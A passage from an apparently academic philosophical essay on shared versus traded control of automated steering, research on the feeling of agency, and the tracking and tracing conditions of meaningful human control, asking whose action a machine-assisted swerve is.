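| Shared control, driver watching | 8° | Either's, but the driver's three times as much | Either | Neither's, though it is closer to the driver's |
| Shared control, driver reading a message | 8° | As above | The machine | As above |
| Shared control on a sloping road, driver watching | 2° | As above | Either | The machine's |
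| Shared control, both aiming at 10° | 10° | As above | Either | Both |
| Traded control before the override, driver watching | 2° | The machine's, unless the driver's change of aim makes her override it | Either | The machine's |
| Traded control after the override | 10° | The driver's | The driver | The driver's |

These measures correspond to tests discussed earlier. The first is a graded version of the sensitivity condition, the second is close to Frankfurt's guidance, and the third resembles the plan view. Combining them into a single percentage would hide their disagreements. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) sensibly classifies the state of a shared steering wheel by two separate criteria, who holds the initiative and whether the human's and the machine's intentions agree.

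We also have to specify what is being shared. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The software blended the direction they chose with the direction straight to the object, but the joystick set the speed for most of the way. Even when the software alone set the direction, the person still decided whether the arm moved, because it stayed still unless they pushed the stick.

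### An angle nobody aimed at

Neither party was aiming at 8 degrees. On a strict version of the movement view, then, nobody intentionally turned the wheel to that angle.

Drivers rarely have an exact steering angle in mind, so this is less troubling than it sounds. The driver meant to pass the cyclist with room to spare. If 8 degrees achieves that, she can have passed him intentionally without intending that exact angle, just as someone can intentionally walk across a field while the wind pushes her a little to one side. It is still an open question whether she did it alone, since the machine was also steering around him.

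But this answer only works if the result still fits a broader description of what she was trying to do. Suppose a crate is in the middle of the lane. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left of it and the machine 10 degrees to the right, with equal stiffness. The wheel stays at zero and the car hits the crate. Izadi and colleagues found the same cancellation in a simulation, where the wheel hardly turned when the driver and the automation had opposed aims and the automation's stiffness was fixed.

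The problem also arises in systems without steering wheels. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports a search of 20,000 simulated scenarios that found such collisions even when the simulated human's commands were nearly optimal. In some of them, the human and the robot had headed for opposite sides of an obstacle.

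Nobody intentionally drove into the crate. The driver intentionally pulled left, which helped keep the car straight, but going straight was not part of what she was trying to do. The same is true of the machine, if it is an agent. Yet both pulls were necessary for the collision, because if either party had let go, the other would have steered clear. So two parties can each steer competently and together produce something that neither did intentionally. Two people who agree on a compromise do intend it, but that requires a shared intention, which the model does not include.

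Traded control avoids this conflict because only one party steers at a time. Izadi and colleagues instead propose making the motor less stiff when the driver opposes it, while still ensuring the minimum torque needed for a safe manoeuvre. In their simulation, this reduced the conflict and let the wheel turn. However, they assumed that the system already knew the driver's intended angle and stiffness. A real car would have to estimate both. It could estimate stiffness from the force of the driver's grip, but it would need another way to work out the intended angle.

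### Comparing the two modes

George and colleagues compared shared and traded control in their simulator study with the undetected motorcyclist. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel.

Each trial covered about 1.4 kilometres of two-way country road and took a little over 100 seconds. The participant's car travelled at 50 km/h and the other traffic at 40, so participants had to overtake nine vehicles while watching for five oncoming vehicles. After one trial of manual driving, each person completed four trials in each automated mode, in random order. The researchers varied the position of the motorcyclist and warned participants that the system could make mistakes and that they would need to intervene.

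In both modes, the software tried to follow a path the researchers had recorded in advance. Under traded control, a light turn of the wheel gave the driver full authority. It took just over 0.2 newton metres of torque, roughly that of a 100-gram weight hanging from the end of a 20-centimetre lever.

George and colleagues made eight predictions about how driving would differ between the modes, and the data supported four. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also intervened more often, pulled less hard on the wheel at their peak, and left more time before a possible collision with the motorcyclist. George and colleagues found no clear difference in how strongly the two torques opposed each other, how often drivers reversed their steering, how smoothly the car moved, or how far it strayed from the software's path.

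The result about time in hand is fragile. It does not meet the stricter significance threshold used in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation that includes an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

The reaction times also need careful interpretation, because the researchers measured them differently in the two modes. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque first opposed the software's, and under traded control, it began when the driver gained authority. The spring model suggests that a driver holding the wheel firmly opposes the motor as soon as it pulls away from her line, even if she hasn't seen the motorcyclist. Some of the quick reactions under shared control may therefore have come only from the stiffness of drivers' arms. The count of interventions has a similar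 weakness.

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues based five of these on properties that a system under meaningful human control should have, and added two about safety and trust. Suryana gives the estimated differences between the modes:

| What participants rated | How much higher under shared control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
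| Having sufficient control | 1.03 | Yes |
| The car understanding their intentions | 0.38 | No |
| Understanding the car's behaviour | 0.85 | Yes |
| Working together towards the same goal | 0.79 | Yes |
| Feeling responsible for the driving | 0.28 | No |
| Feeling safe | 1.17 | Yes |
| Trusting the car | 0.68 | Yes |

George and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. They also point out that the car never understood anyone, because its path was fixed. Participants' sense of being understood came from how well the car's behaviour happened to suit them.

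Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, probably because they knew from the start that preventing crashes was their job. In a written answer at the end, one participant reported feeling less responsible when the car could have completed a manoeuvre without them, and when shared control seemed to force a move on them.

George and colleagues made 15 predictions about how drivers' ratings would relate to their driving, and only one held up, the link between conflicting torques and not feeling understood. Contrary to another prediction, later reactions to the failure went with higher ratings of control. George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late have to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Complacency does not explain this result well, because shared control had both the quicker reactions and the higher ratings.

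In an exploratory analysis, participants tended to feel less in control on trials where the car strayed further from the software's path. If straying reflects the driver's influence, people felt least in control when they were influencing the car most. However, struggling with the wheel could have caused both the straying and the weaker feeling of control, and this relation is weak, like the link with reaction time.

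The study's sample was too small to show much about how common these patterns are. The researchers used basic versions of both modes, without warnings or adaptation to the driver. They also staged only failures in which the human could see what the software had missed. If the car had instead detected something in the driver's blind spot, she might feel just as much in control when resisting it, and be wrong to resist.

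### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

The *sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Psychologists often measure it by asking people to rate how much control they felt. A less direct method uses *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this method in a simulated flying task with different autopilot settings. Binding was weaker when the autopilot did more of the task.

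That is what we would expect if the feeling reflected how much a person contributed. Collier and colleagues' results with the robot arm look similar. As the software's weight rose from 0 to 1, people felt less in control, although the arm took shorter paths. When the weight differed by only 0.1 between two attempts, most people thought it was the same.

But Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found almost the reverse. In two experiments, sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that the computer was removing part of their error. At 90% automation, someone who was 100 pixels off would see the cursor only 10 pixels off. People's ratings of their control rose with some automation, levelled off, and began to decline only when automation exceeded 90%. By the first of our three measures,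 people at 90% automation had a tenth of the influence over the cursor.

The likely explanation is that Ueda and colleagues' software had the same target as the participants, so it put the cursor where they wanted it. Collier and colleagues' software sent the arm straight towards the object, which was often not the direction the person was pushing. Collier and colleagues found that the more the arm's direction differed from the one people had commanded, the less in control they felt. So in both experiments, people's sense of control depended largely on whether the outcome matched their aim (our third measure), not on whether changing their aim would have changed the outcome.

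*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) also describes a difficult game in which people felt more in control when a computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command. Another research group found the same effect in people who knew the computer was helping them.

So a driver may feel in control of a car simply because it is going where she wants. The feeling depends partly on how much control she has, since Ueda and colleagues' participants felt less in control under full automation than when they had complete control. But it can persist when a person's action does nothing. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key, and told them that the computer would often stop it regardless. On those automatic trials, people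 still rated their control over the stopping at about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 6.8 when the key worked. If the circle flashed as they pressed the key, the rating rose to about 6.1, though the flash was unrelated to the stopping.

People can also underestimate their own control. According to Wen and colleagues' review, the presence of another person or a robot can reduce the sense of agency even in people who have full control.

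People can judge that they caused an outcome without feeling that they did. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studied people who gave a computer an instruction that it then carried out. An indirect measure based on time estimates showed no sense of agency over the final outcome, but when the instruction was specific and the outcome meaningful, people judged that they had caused it. Similarly, if the research leader tells her secretary agent to decline a particular meeting, she may not feel that she did anything when the refusal goes out, and still be right to think that she turned the meeting down.

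Designers can influence how much agency people feel without giving them more control. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* mentions a braking task in which delaying the machine's help improved performance, while people reported about as much agency as they did without help. This may make a device more pleasant to use, but it makes users' reports even less reliable as evidence of who did what.

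A driver's feeling of control may still affect whether she is guiding the car. Wen and colleagues argue that people pay closer attention to events they feel they control, so a driver who has lost that feeling may stop watching the road. But a stronger feeling does not always make people more careful. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) found that more reliable automation went with both a stronger sense of agency and more risk-taking. To learn whether a driver controls a shared wheel, it is better to have her aim for a different line and see whether the car follows, or to introduce an error and see whether she corrects it.

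## Testing for human reasons and human understanding: tracking and tracing

Having the driver aim for a different line can show only whether the car responds to her. Tracking tests whether the car responds to what matters, such as the cyclist's safety, and tracing tests whether anyone understands the car well enough to answer for what it does. Both tests come from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control.

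### Guidance control

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is a process, such as deliberation or habit.

Veluwenkamp breaks responsiveness into two parts. The mechanism would lead the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on them in some. Acting on them in only some circumstances is enough because people can be to blame for ignoring reasons they recognise. For example, a man who knows he should go home but orders another drink has given in to temptation. He can still be to blame, because the same deliberation would have led him to go home if his wife had rung to say the house was on fire.

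Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe someone with a better excuse, an agoraphobic who sees that a person in the street needs help. He recognises the reason to go out, but his phobia makes acting on it extremely hard. Potent drugs, brain lesions and direct manipulation of the brain can excuse people in a similar way.

Guidance control depends only on the mechanism that actually operates. Jones can have it when he kills Smith for his own reasons, even if Black is waiting to take over Jones's brain and would not have let him decide otherwise. Frankfurt's guidance, by contrast, depends on the agent being able to intervene.

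The ownership condition deals with people whose deliberation works well enough but who have reason not to regard it as theirs, for instance because someone brainwashed them. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by *taking responsibility* for it. To do this, a person must see, based on her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows she is relying on a random device, so she must accept that others will hold her accountable for the result.

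### Is the machine part of her mechanism?

A coin is already outside the person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go much further by counting an autonomous system as part of the human's mechanism. They appeal to extended mind theory, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In its best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries, much as other people consult their memories. If the notebook can be part of his memory, perhaps a targeting system can be part of a commander's decision-making.

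The notebook is very different from the steering system. The man wrote the entries himself, and after reading one he still decides for himself where to go. The driver does not consult the steering system before the car swerves, and engineers she has never met decided what it would do. In Buckareff's terms, the notebook is closer than the steering system to the reliable prosthetic.

It is also unclear whose mechanism the system would be part of. The car's software would be part of the driver's mechanism, the designers' and perhaps the legislators', and copies of it would be part of the mechanisms of thousands of other drivers. If it is part of all these people's mechanisms, we learn little about the driver in particular by saying it is part of hers.

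Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may not need to claim that such systems are literally part of the mechanism. They say that *if* we consider them part of it, Fischer and Ravizza's conditions may give us an account of meaningful human control. We can read this as a proposal to apply the same two conditions to a larger whole, and judge it by whether it identifies the people who ought to answer for what machines do.

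If we want to know whose action the swerve was, we can't just assume that the steering system is part of the process by which the driver decides and acts. If it were, the swerve would already be her action, so using this premise to show that the swerve was hers would be circular.

### From responsiveness to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the first of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions using the idea of tracking, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Nozick wanted to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. Suppose a viewer is watching this year's Wimbledon final, in which Federer is about to beat Nadal, and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, concludes that he is this year's champion and switches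 off. Play then resumes and he wins. She had good grounds for her belief, and it turned out to be true, but it wasn't knowledge.

According to Nozick, someone knows a proposition *P* only if:

1. *P* is true.
2. She believes *P*.
3. If *P* were false, she would not believe it.
4. If *P* were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition, because she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had gone on to lose. The fourth condition also covers situations that differ a little from the actual one, so it is not trivial even though *P* is true. Both conditions concern what *would* happen, so a record of correct answers cannot establish that they are met.

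Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gets every new picture right, but it has learned to detect snow, because the wolves in its training photos mostly stood in snow and the huskies did not.

| Photo | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf |
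| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky |

If people test the classifier only on photos like those in the first two rows, it will look perfect. The husky in snow shows that it violates Nozick's third condition, and the wolf on grass shows that it violates the fourth.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on teams of people and drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) separates the two halves of the tracking condition. He calls responsiveness to the facts *world-tracking* and responsiveness to human reasons *reason-tracking*.

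A system can do well at one and badly at the other. Longo cites a study of drones that estimate casualties' heart rates from the air. The estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and the method failed in a third of recordings. Blood, dirt, movement and skin tone all affected it. A rescue system that relied on such readings could have good priorities and still send help to the wrong people. Conversely, a car might detect every cyclist but give them no more room than it gives a bollard.

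Fischer and Ravizza's standard is too lenient for machines. It suits people, because we can blame someone who recognises a reason and does not act on it. But a car that recognised most cyclists and avoided only some of them would be useless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say we must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Engineers can also make the task easier instead of improving the machine. A car that copes badly with cyclists may meet the threshold if it has its own lanes.

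The reasons need not be the operator's, so a car can pass the tracking test without following its driver's private interpretation of the traffic rules. The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who launches an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They argue the weapon satisfies both tracking and tracing, because it responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing.

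### From ownership to tracing

The drunk driver is responsible for the crash because his condition traces back to his own decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With complex machines, such a trace can end in many places. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision-avoidance systems on modern aircraft, to which pilots normally defer in split-second emergencies. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that a pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips the check and later finds that the system prevents her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to that omission. But she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of what she knows. If one of them failed to do their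 job, the trace may lead past her to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person understands, or is in a position to understand, both the system and their own answerability for its effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this test even when its staff collectively have all the necessary knowledge. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No one understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, which leaves a responsibility gap.

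Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would need to know before deploying an autonomous weapon: its range and accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software. Official procedures can require her to assess all this, but they can't ensure that she is able to.

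The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the test easier to pass than the example suggests. The programmers could surely have worked out that people might blame them, and if that is enough, they satisfy both requirements and there is no gap. In discussing the example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require actual awareness, which is also closer to Fischer and Ravizza's idea of taking responsibility. But on this stricter reading, people can make a system fail the test by never wondering whether they will have to answer for it. The stricter reading seems better for deciding whether a system is ready to use, since someone who has never considered the matter is unlikely to take precautions. It is less suitable for deciding afterwards whom to excuse.

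### Making the tests usable

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four more concrete properties that a system should have:

- It has an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can work. This domain adds the situations in which it ought, or ought not, to work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it shouldn't.
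- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A dangerous mismatch arises if the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats her as being in control.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities. No one's responsibility should exceed their authority, and no one's authority should exceed their ability. A car that waits until the last second to warn its driver leaves her with authority she can't use.
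- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. This means keeping records of those decisions.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, but they think people can't inspect a trace without such links.

They apply the properties to a hypothetical employer who uses software to screen job applicants. The software scores recorded interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. It learned from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations, so it could easily favour applicants who talk like them, which would be another case of detecting the snow. A manager who merely signs off the resulting list has final authority over who gets the job, but has not judged whether the list is any good.

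George and colleagues based five of the ratings in their steering experiment on these properties. They left out the moral design domain because it was the same in both steering modes. Their method covers only the driver, but much of the theory concerns people who are not in the car.

Other researchers have relied on interviews. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software, looking for the reasons they gave in their own words. George and colleagues note that the interviewers did not design their questions to measure meaningful human control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, suggests interviewing people who work with an agent that prepares changes to live software, including about when they believe a human has to approve a change. The guide warns that an organisation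 that holds people responsible while leaving control elsewhere builds in a gap between responsibility and control. It also acknowledges that there is no strong evidence for the practice it recommends.

Tracing seems to be the easier condition to check. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) presents a general diagram of who can influence an autonomous system, from its user to its designers, regulators and society. He finds that the diagram explicitly captures tracing, as a chain of people with the knowledge and ability to exert control. Tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. This is unsurprising, because an investigator can find out what training a commander had by asking her, but has to create or simulate other circumstances to find out what a machine would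 have done in them.

Longo recommends a table of roles for drone swarms. Engineers are responsible for displaying uncertainty faithfully, operators for deciding when to intervene, mission commanders for setting objectives and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. This makes it easier to find the right person after an accident, but if each person knows only their own row, the table could reproduce the gap between the programmers and the commanders. Longo also lets an institution hold the understanding that tracing requires, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that an individual hold it. Longo's condition is easier to satisfy, but their example shows its danger, since an army might "understand" its weapon in the sense that somebody in it knows each relevant fact.

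The tests have also spread beyond weapons and cars. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to research that relies on machine learning, where tracing means understanding a model's behaviour by the standards of the discipline. In their review chapter *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition.

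### Whose reasons does the system track?

The commander's unlawful attack shows why the definition of a reason matters. Her weapon responds to her desire for a military advantage but not to the presence of civilians, which is a reason not to attack whether or not she cares about it.

To support his view that systems should track normative reasons (facts that count for or against doing something), Veluwenkamp goes back to Fischer and Ravizza's excuses. A drug addict wants the high and believes that the drug will provide it. She responds readily to these motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she can't act on the facts that count against taking the drug, such as the better life she would have without it. So Fischer and Ravizza must have meant normative reasons. If meaningful human control gets its plausibility from their theory, tracking has to concern normative reasons too.

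On this reading, the commander's weapon seems to fail the tracking test, although she is clearly to blame for the attack. Whether a system tracks normative reasons is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is to blame for what it does.

Veluwenkamp reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He distinguishes *agent-relative* from *agent-neutral* reasons. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, that is a reason for him but not for his neighbour, so it is agent-relative. If he should visit her because it would make her happy, anyone who could make her equally happy has the same reason, and it is agent-neutral. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp's argument then runs as follows:

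1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this, since its defenders say that the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

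The swerve illustrates the third step. If the car moves over because a cyclist would otherwise be hurt, it is responding to a fact that is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and the legislator. So we can establish that the car tracks this reason without learning who controls it.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways for defenders of the account to respond. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which commits them to one side of a disputed question in ethics. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are mental states, but then they lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing for that instead, which is the option he prefers.

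Baum and colleagues reply that roles make reasons someone's own. The research leader has reason to make time for certain students because she is *their* supervisor, and reason to keep manuscripts confidential because she belongs to an institution with a rule about it. Even if the rule ultimately rests on considerations that apply to everyone, they enter her normative agenda through her roles, so the reasons her secretary agent tracks are hers. Baum and colleagues accept that their account therefore applies only when someone has a suitable role.

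The reply works well for the secretary agent, but a utilitarian could object that a role settles whose job it is to act on a reason, not whose reason it is. It is also unclear how much tracking contributes. If the research leader is responsible because she is the students' supervisor, we can establish that from her role without finding out how her agent would behave in other circumstances. So the reply may be closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred option than it looks. The reply helps less with the swerve, because the driver, the designer and the legislator all have roles that give them reason to protect cyclists.

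### Does passing both tests make it someone's action?

None of these papers uses tracking and tracing to decide whose action something was. The following original analysis is about whether an outcome that passes both tests must be someone's action, brought about without a deviant causal chain.

| Case | Does it pass tracking? | Does it pass tracing? | Is the outcome this person's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
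| A patient whose arm a neurophysiologist moves to match her intentions | Yes, if he matches them reliably | Yes, through him | Probably not |
| A legislator whose law makes a car stop at a wreck | Yes | Yes, through a designer | No |
| A designer who is asleep when the car she designed swerves | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, and the tests don't settle it |
| A child who steers a toy drone at a cat | Only for what the child wants | No | Yes |

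Peacocke's neurophysiologist seems to pass both tests. Tracking here closely resembles the sensitivity condition, which his case satisfies, so it has the same weakness. Tracing holds because he understands his equipment and knows that people would blame him if he misused it.

However, this case is less decisive than it looks. If he acts on a whim, her arm does not reliably track her intentions. In the twenty-year case it does, but she may be acting after all. An intermediate case causes trouble. Suppose he runs an experiment for one afternoon, and his protocol requires him to produce whatever movement she intends. Her arm then tracks every intention she might form that afternoon. But he still decides each time to follow the protocol, and the natural verdict is that he is the one moving her arm.

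The result is clearer if the car that overrode John and pulled over at the wreck did so because of a law that a legislator had proposed. The car tracks both her reasons and the facts, because it would have driven on if either the law or the wreck had been absent. Tracing holds as well, because one of the car's designers understands the system and accepts that he may have to answer for it. Tracking therefore picks out the legislator, who may know nothing about software, and tracing picks out the designer, who may think the law is foolish. Neither test requires one person to both have the reasons and understand the machine, whereas the causal theory requires the action to come from the person's own intention. The legislator formed no intention about this stop and may have died before it happened, so stopping the car was not her action, although getting the law passed was.

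We can remove this complication by giving both parts to one person. An engineer decides how much room cars should leave for cyclists, writes the software that makes them do it, knows where it fails, and accepts that people will hold her to account. Years later, while she is asleep in another country, one of the cars swerves around our cyclist and leaves exactly the room she chose.

It seems more accurate to say that the engineer made cars of this kind give way to cyclists, and that this swerve was one result, than to call the swerve hers. There is some reason to call it hers. If a man rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens his door, and it kills a burglar, most people would say that he killed the burglar, even if he slept through it. But the shotgun, like the queen's poison, does only the one thing he had in mind when he set it up. The car was responding to a road that the engineer had never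 seen, and she could not have corrected its path herself.

Even if that is wrong, tracing does not help decide the matter. The engineer could have done everything just as before without it ever occurring to her, as it never occurred to the weapon's programmers, that anyone might hold her responsible. On the stricter reading, tracing would then fail unless someone else satisfied it. But her intentions, her design and the car's behaviour would be the same, so if she swerved the car in the original story, she swerved it in this one too.

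An outcome can also be someone's action without passing the tests. A six-year-old flies a toy drone at the neighbour's cat to make it run, turning the drone each time the cat dodges. He doesn't understand that the blades could injure the cat or that people might fairly blame him. Suppose his parents and the manufacturer don't understand the danger either, so tracing fails. The drone responds to what he wants but not to the cat's welfare, so on Veluwenkamp's reading it probably fails tracking too. Chasing the cat is still plainly the boy's action. He meant to do it, he guided the drone throughout, and the chase happened the way he intended. His lack of understanding bears on whether we should blame him.

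Tracking is more useful for detecting deviance. Nozick's conditions exclude beliefs that are true by luck, and the man whose shot stampeded the pigs got the death he wanted by luck. The car mistook a strip of tar for the edge of the lane, so it would have swerved even without the cyclist. This fault both prevents the car from tracking the cyclist and makes the causal path deviant. Engineers can look for such faults before anything goes wrong by showing a classifier huskies in the snow or driving a car past fresh tar on an empty road. If the car doesn't swerve at the tar and moves over only for cyclists, we have good evidence that its swerves are not flukes, but not yet that they are anyone's actions.

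## Deciding whose action it is: the human's, a joint action, a combined agent's or nobody's

Suppose the driver's case passes every test. The car swerved because of the cyclist, and she was watching and could have stopped it. We could still describe what happened in four ways. She swerved, using the car. She and the car swerved together. A larger agent swerved, with her and the car as its parts. Or the car changed course and nobody did anything. (If the machine is an agent in its own right, there is also the possibility that the car did it alone.)

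Most of the philosophers who defend these descriptions want to know who is responsible when a machine does harm, so we have to adapt their arguments somewhat before we can use them to decide whose action it was.

### Horses, dogs and cars

Köhler holds that people use automated systems as instruments, even if those systems are agents. People already use agents this way when they ride horses, plough with cattle, or train dogs to find drugs or guard property. None of these animals is morally responsible for what it does, but we have familiar norms for deciding which humans are. Someone who sells a police dog must have trained it well enough for the job, made sure a handler can control it, and warned the buyer of the risks. The handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler would apply stricter versions of these norms to the designers and users of AI, because they have more control over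 the machine than people have over a dog.

He thinks it makes no moral difference whether the instrument is an agent. Someone who uses a dog with a five percent chance of hurting a bystander seems just as responsible as someone who uses an erratic machine with the same chance. Unpredictability is no excuse either. Choosing an armed robot while knowing that nobody can predict what it will do is reckless, whereas using an unpredictable chess engine is fine because chess moves don't hurt anyone.

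This is convincing about responsibility, but a handler can be responsible for a dog's bite without having bitten anyone. To settle whose action it is, we have to add that what an instrument does counts as something its user does. That is plainly true of a hammer, which doesn't choose where to land, and the carpenter hits the nail when the hammer does. But an instrument that chooses its own steps seems to come between the user and the result, much as the builder came between the couple and the bricks.

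Horse riding is a useful test because we have long experience of talking about riders. A rider who gets her horse to jump a fence can say "I jumped it", although the horse did the jumping. If the horse then shies at a plastic bag, she can't say "I shied". When the horse picks its way down a stony path, she is riding down the path, but the horse is placing its feet. Her action seems to include the journey and the movements she called for, but not the movements she left to the horse.

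A defender of the instrument view can reply that tools have long done some of the steps in our actions, and the actions are still ours. A photographer whose camera focuses automatically still took the picture, and if it is sharp, she took a sharp picture. That is true, but she also chose the moment and pressed the shutter. If she straps a camera to a tree and it photographs a passing fox while she is asleep, she can say she got a picture of a fox, but it is less clear that she was photographing one.

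The driver pressed her button ten minutes before the swerve, so she is more like the photographer with the camera in the tree, except that she is awake and can intervene. The instrument view therefore can't establish that the swerve is her action without the guidance test.

### Acting through a proxy

People can also do things through someone who acts on their behalf. When a spokesperson announces that a company is closing a factory, the company has announced it. When a solicitor with power of attorney signs the contract, the client has sold her house, even if she is asleep at the time. This requires only that she has given him the role and that the people concerned accept what he does in that role as her action.

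This works for acts that depend on such acceptance, like announcing, selling, promising and refusing. It doesn't work for eating lunch, or for swerving, because nobody's acceptance can make a car's movement the driver's own.

The secretary agent is therefore a better candidate for a proxy than the car. When it declines a student's request to meet on Thursday, the student can rightly complain that the research leader turned him down, although she never knew about the request. She refused him by proxy, but it doesn't follow that she intentionally cut back on supervising students.

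The refusal would be hers even if software cannot be a proxy. One might doubt that it can, since a human spokesperson understands the role and uses judgement in it. Perhaps the agent's messages are more like letters she signed in advance, but such a letter can also refuse someone on her behalf.

The limits of the agent's role as a proxy cause more trouble. If the agent promises a student a job, the person it represents may protest that it had no authority to. Whether she has made a promise then depends on what she authorised and what the student could reasonably assume, and people are still working out what to assume about software that writes in someone's name. The idea of a proxy also doesn't help when the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, because the manuscript has leaked whether or not anyone accepts the agent as her representative.

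### Doing it together

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots are agents but do not act on their own. He grades agents by what they can do. The simplest pursue a goal using representations of their surroundings, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. Others also follow rules. *Supervised* agents do both under an authority who can stop them or take over. *Responsible* agents can also understand criticism of their conduct and respond by defending or changing it. Nyholm classes automated cars as supervised agents, along with small children, though a child can do many more kinds of things.

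For Nyholm, whether a supervised agent is also collaborating depends on who set the goal. A child who plays with her toys while her father watches is acting on her own. If he tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, they are doing the gardening together, even if she does all the raking. Automated cars get their destinations from travellers and their safety rules from designers and lawmakers, so on this view they collaborate with people.

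In Nyholm's main example, an adult and a child rob a bank. It was the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They rob the bank together, but only the adult is responsible. In the same way, a driver could be responsible for what she and her car do together, even if the car does most of it.

The car may have more than one senior partner. The traveller decides where it goes, while the manufacturer updates its software and monitors how it drives. Nyholm leaves open which of them is more responsible, but suggests asking who can start or stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it on the road, and who understands roughly how it works.

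Köhler agrees that such cars are supervised agents, but denies that they and their drivers act together. Two people who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. For that they need a *shared intention*, and philosophers disagree about what this involves. For Margaret Gilbert, it requires commitments that oblige each person to the other, which only beings capable of moral agency can undertake. John Searle thinks that "we intend" expresses a basic biological phenomenon, which rules out machines from the start. Köhler therefore chooses Bratman's account, as the one most favourable to Nyholm. In Köhler's statement of it, Anna and Ben share an intention to do something if and only if:

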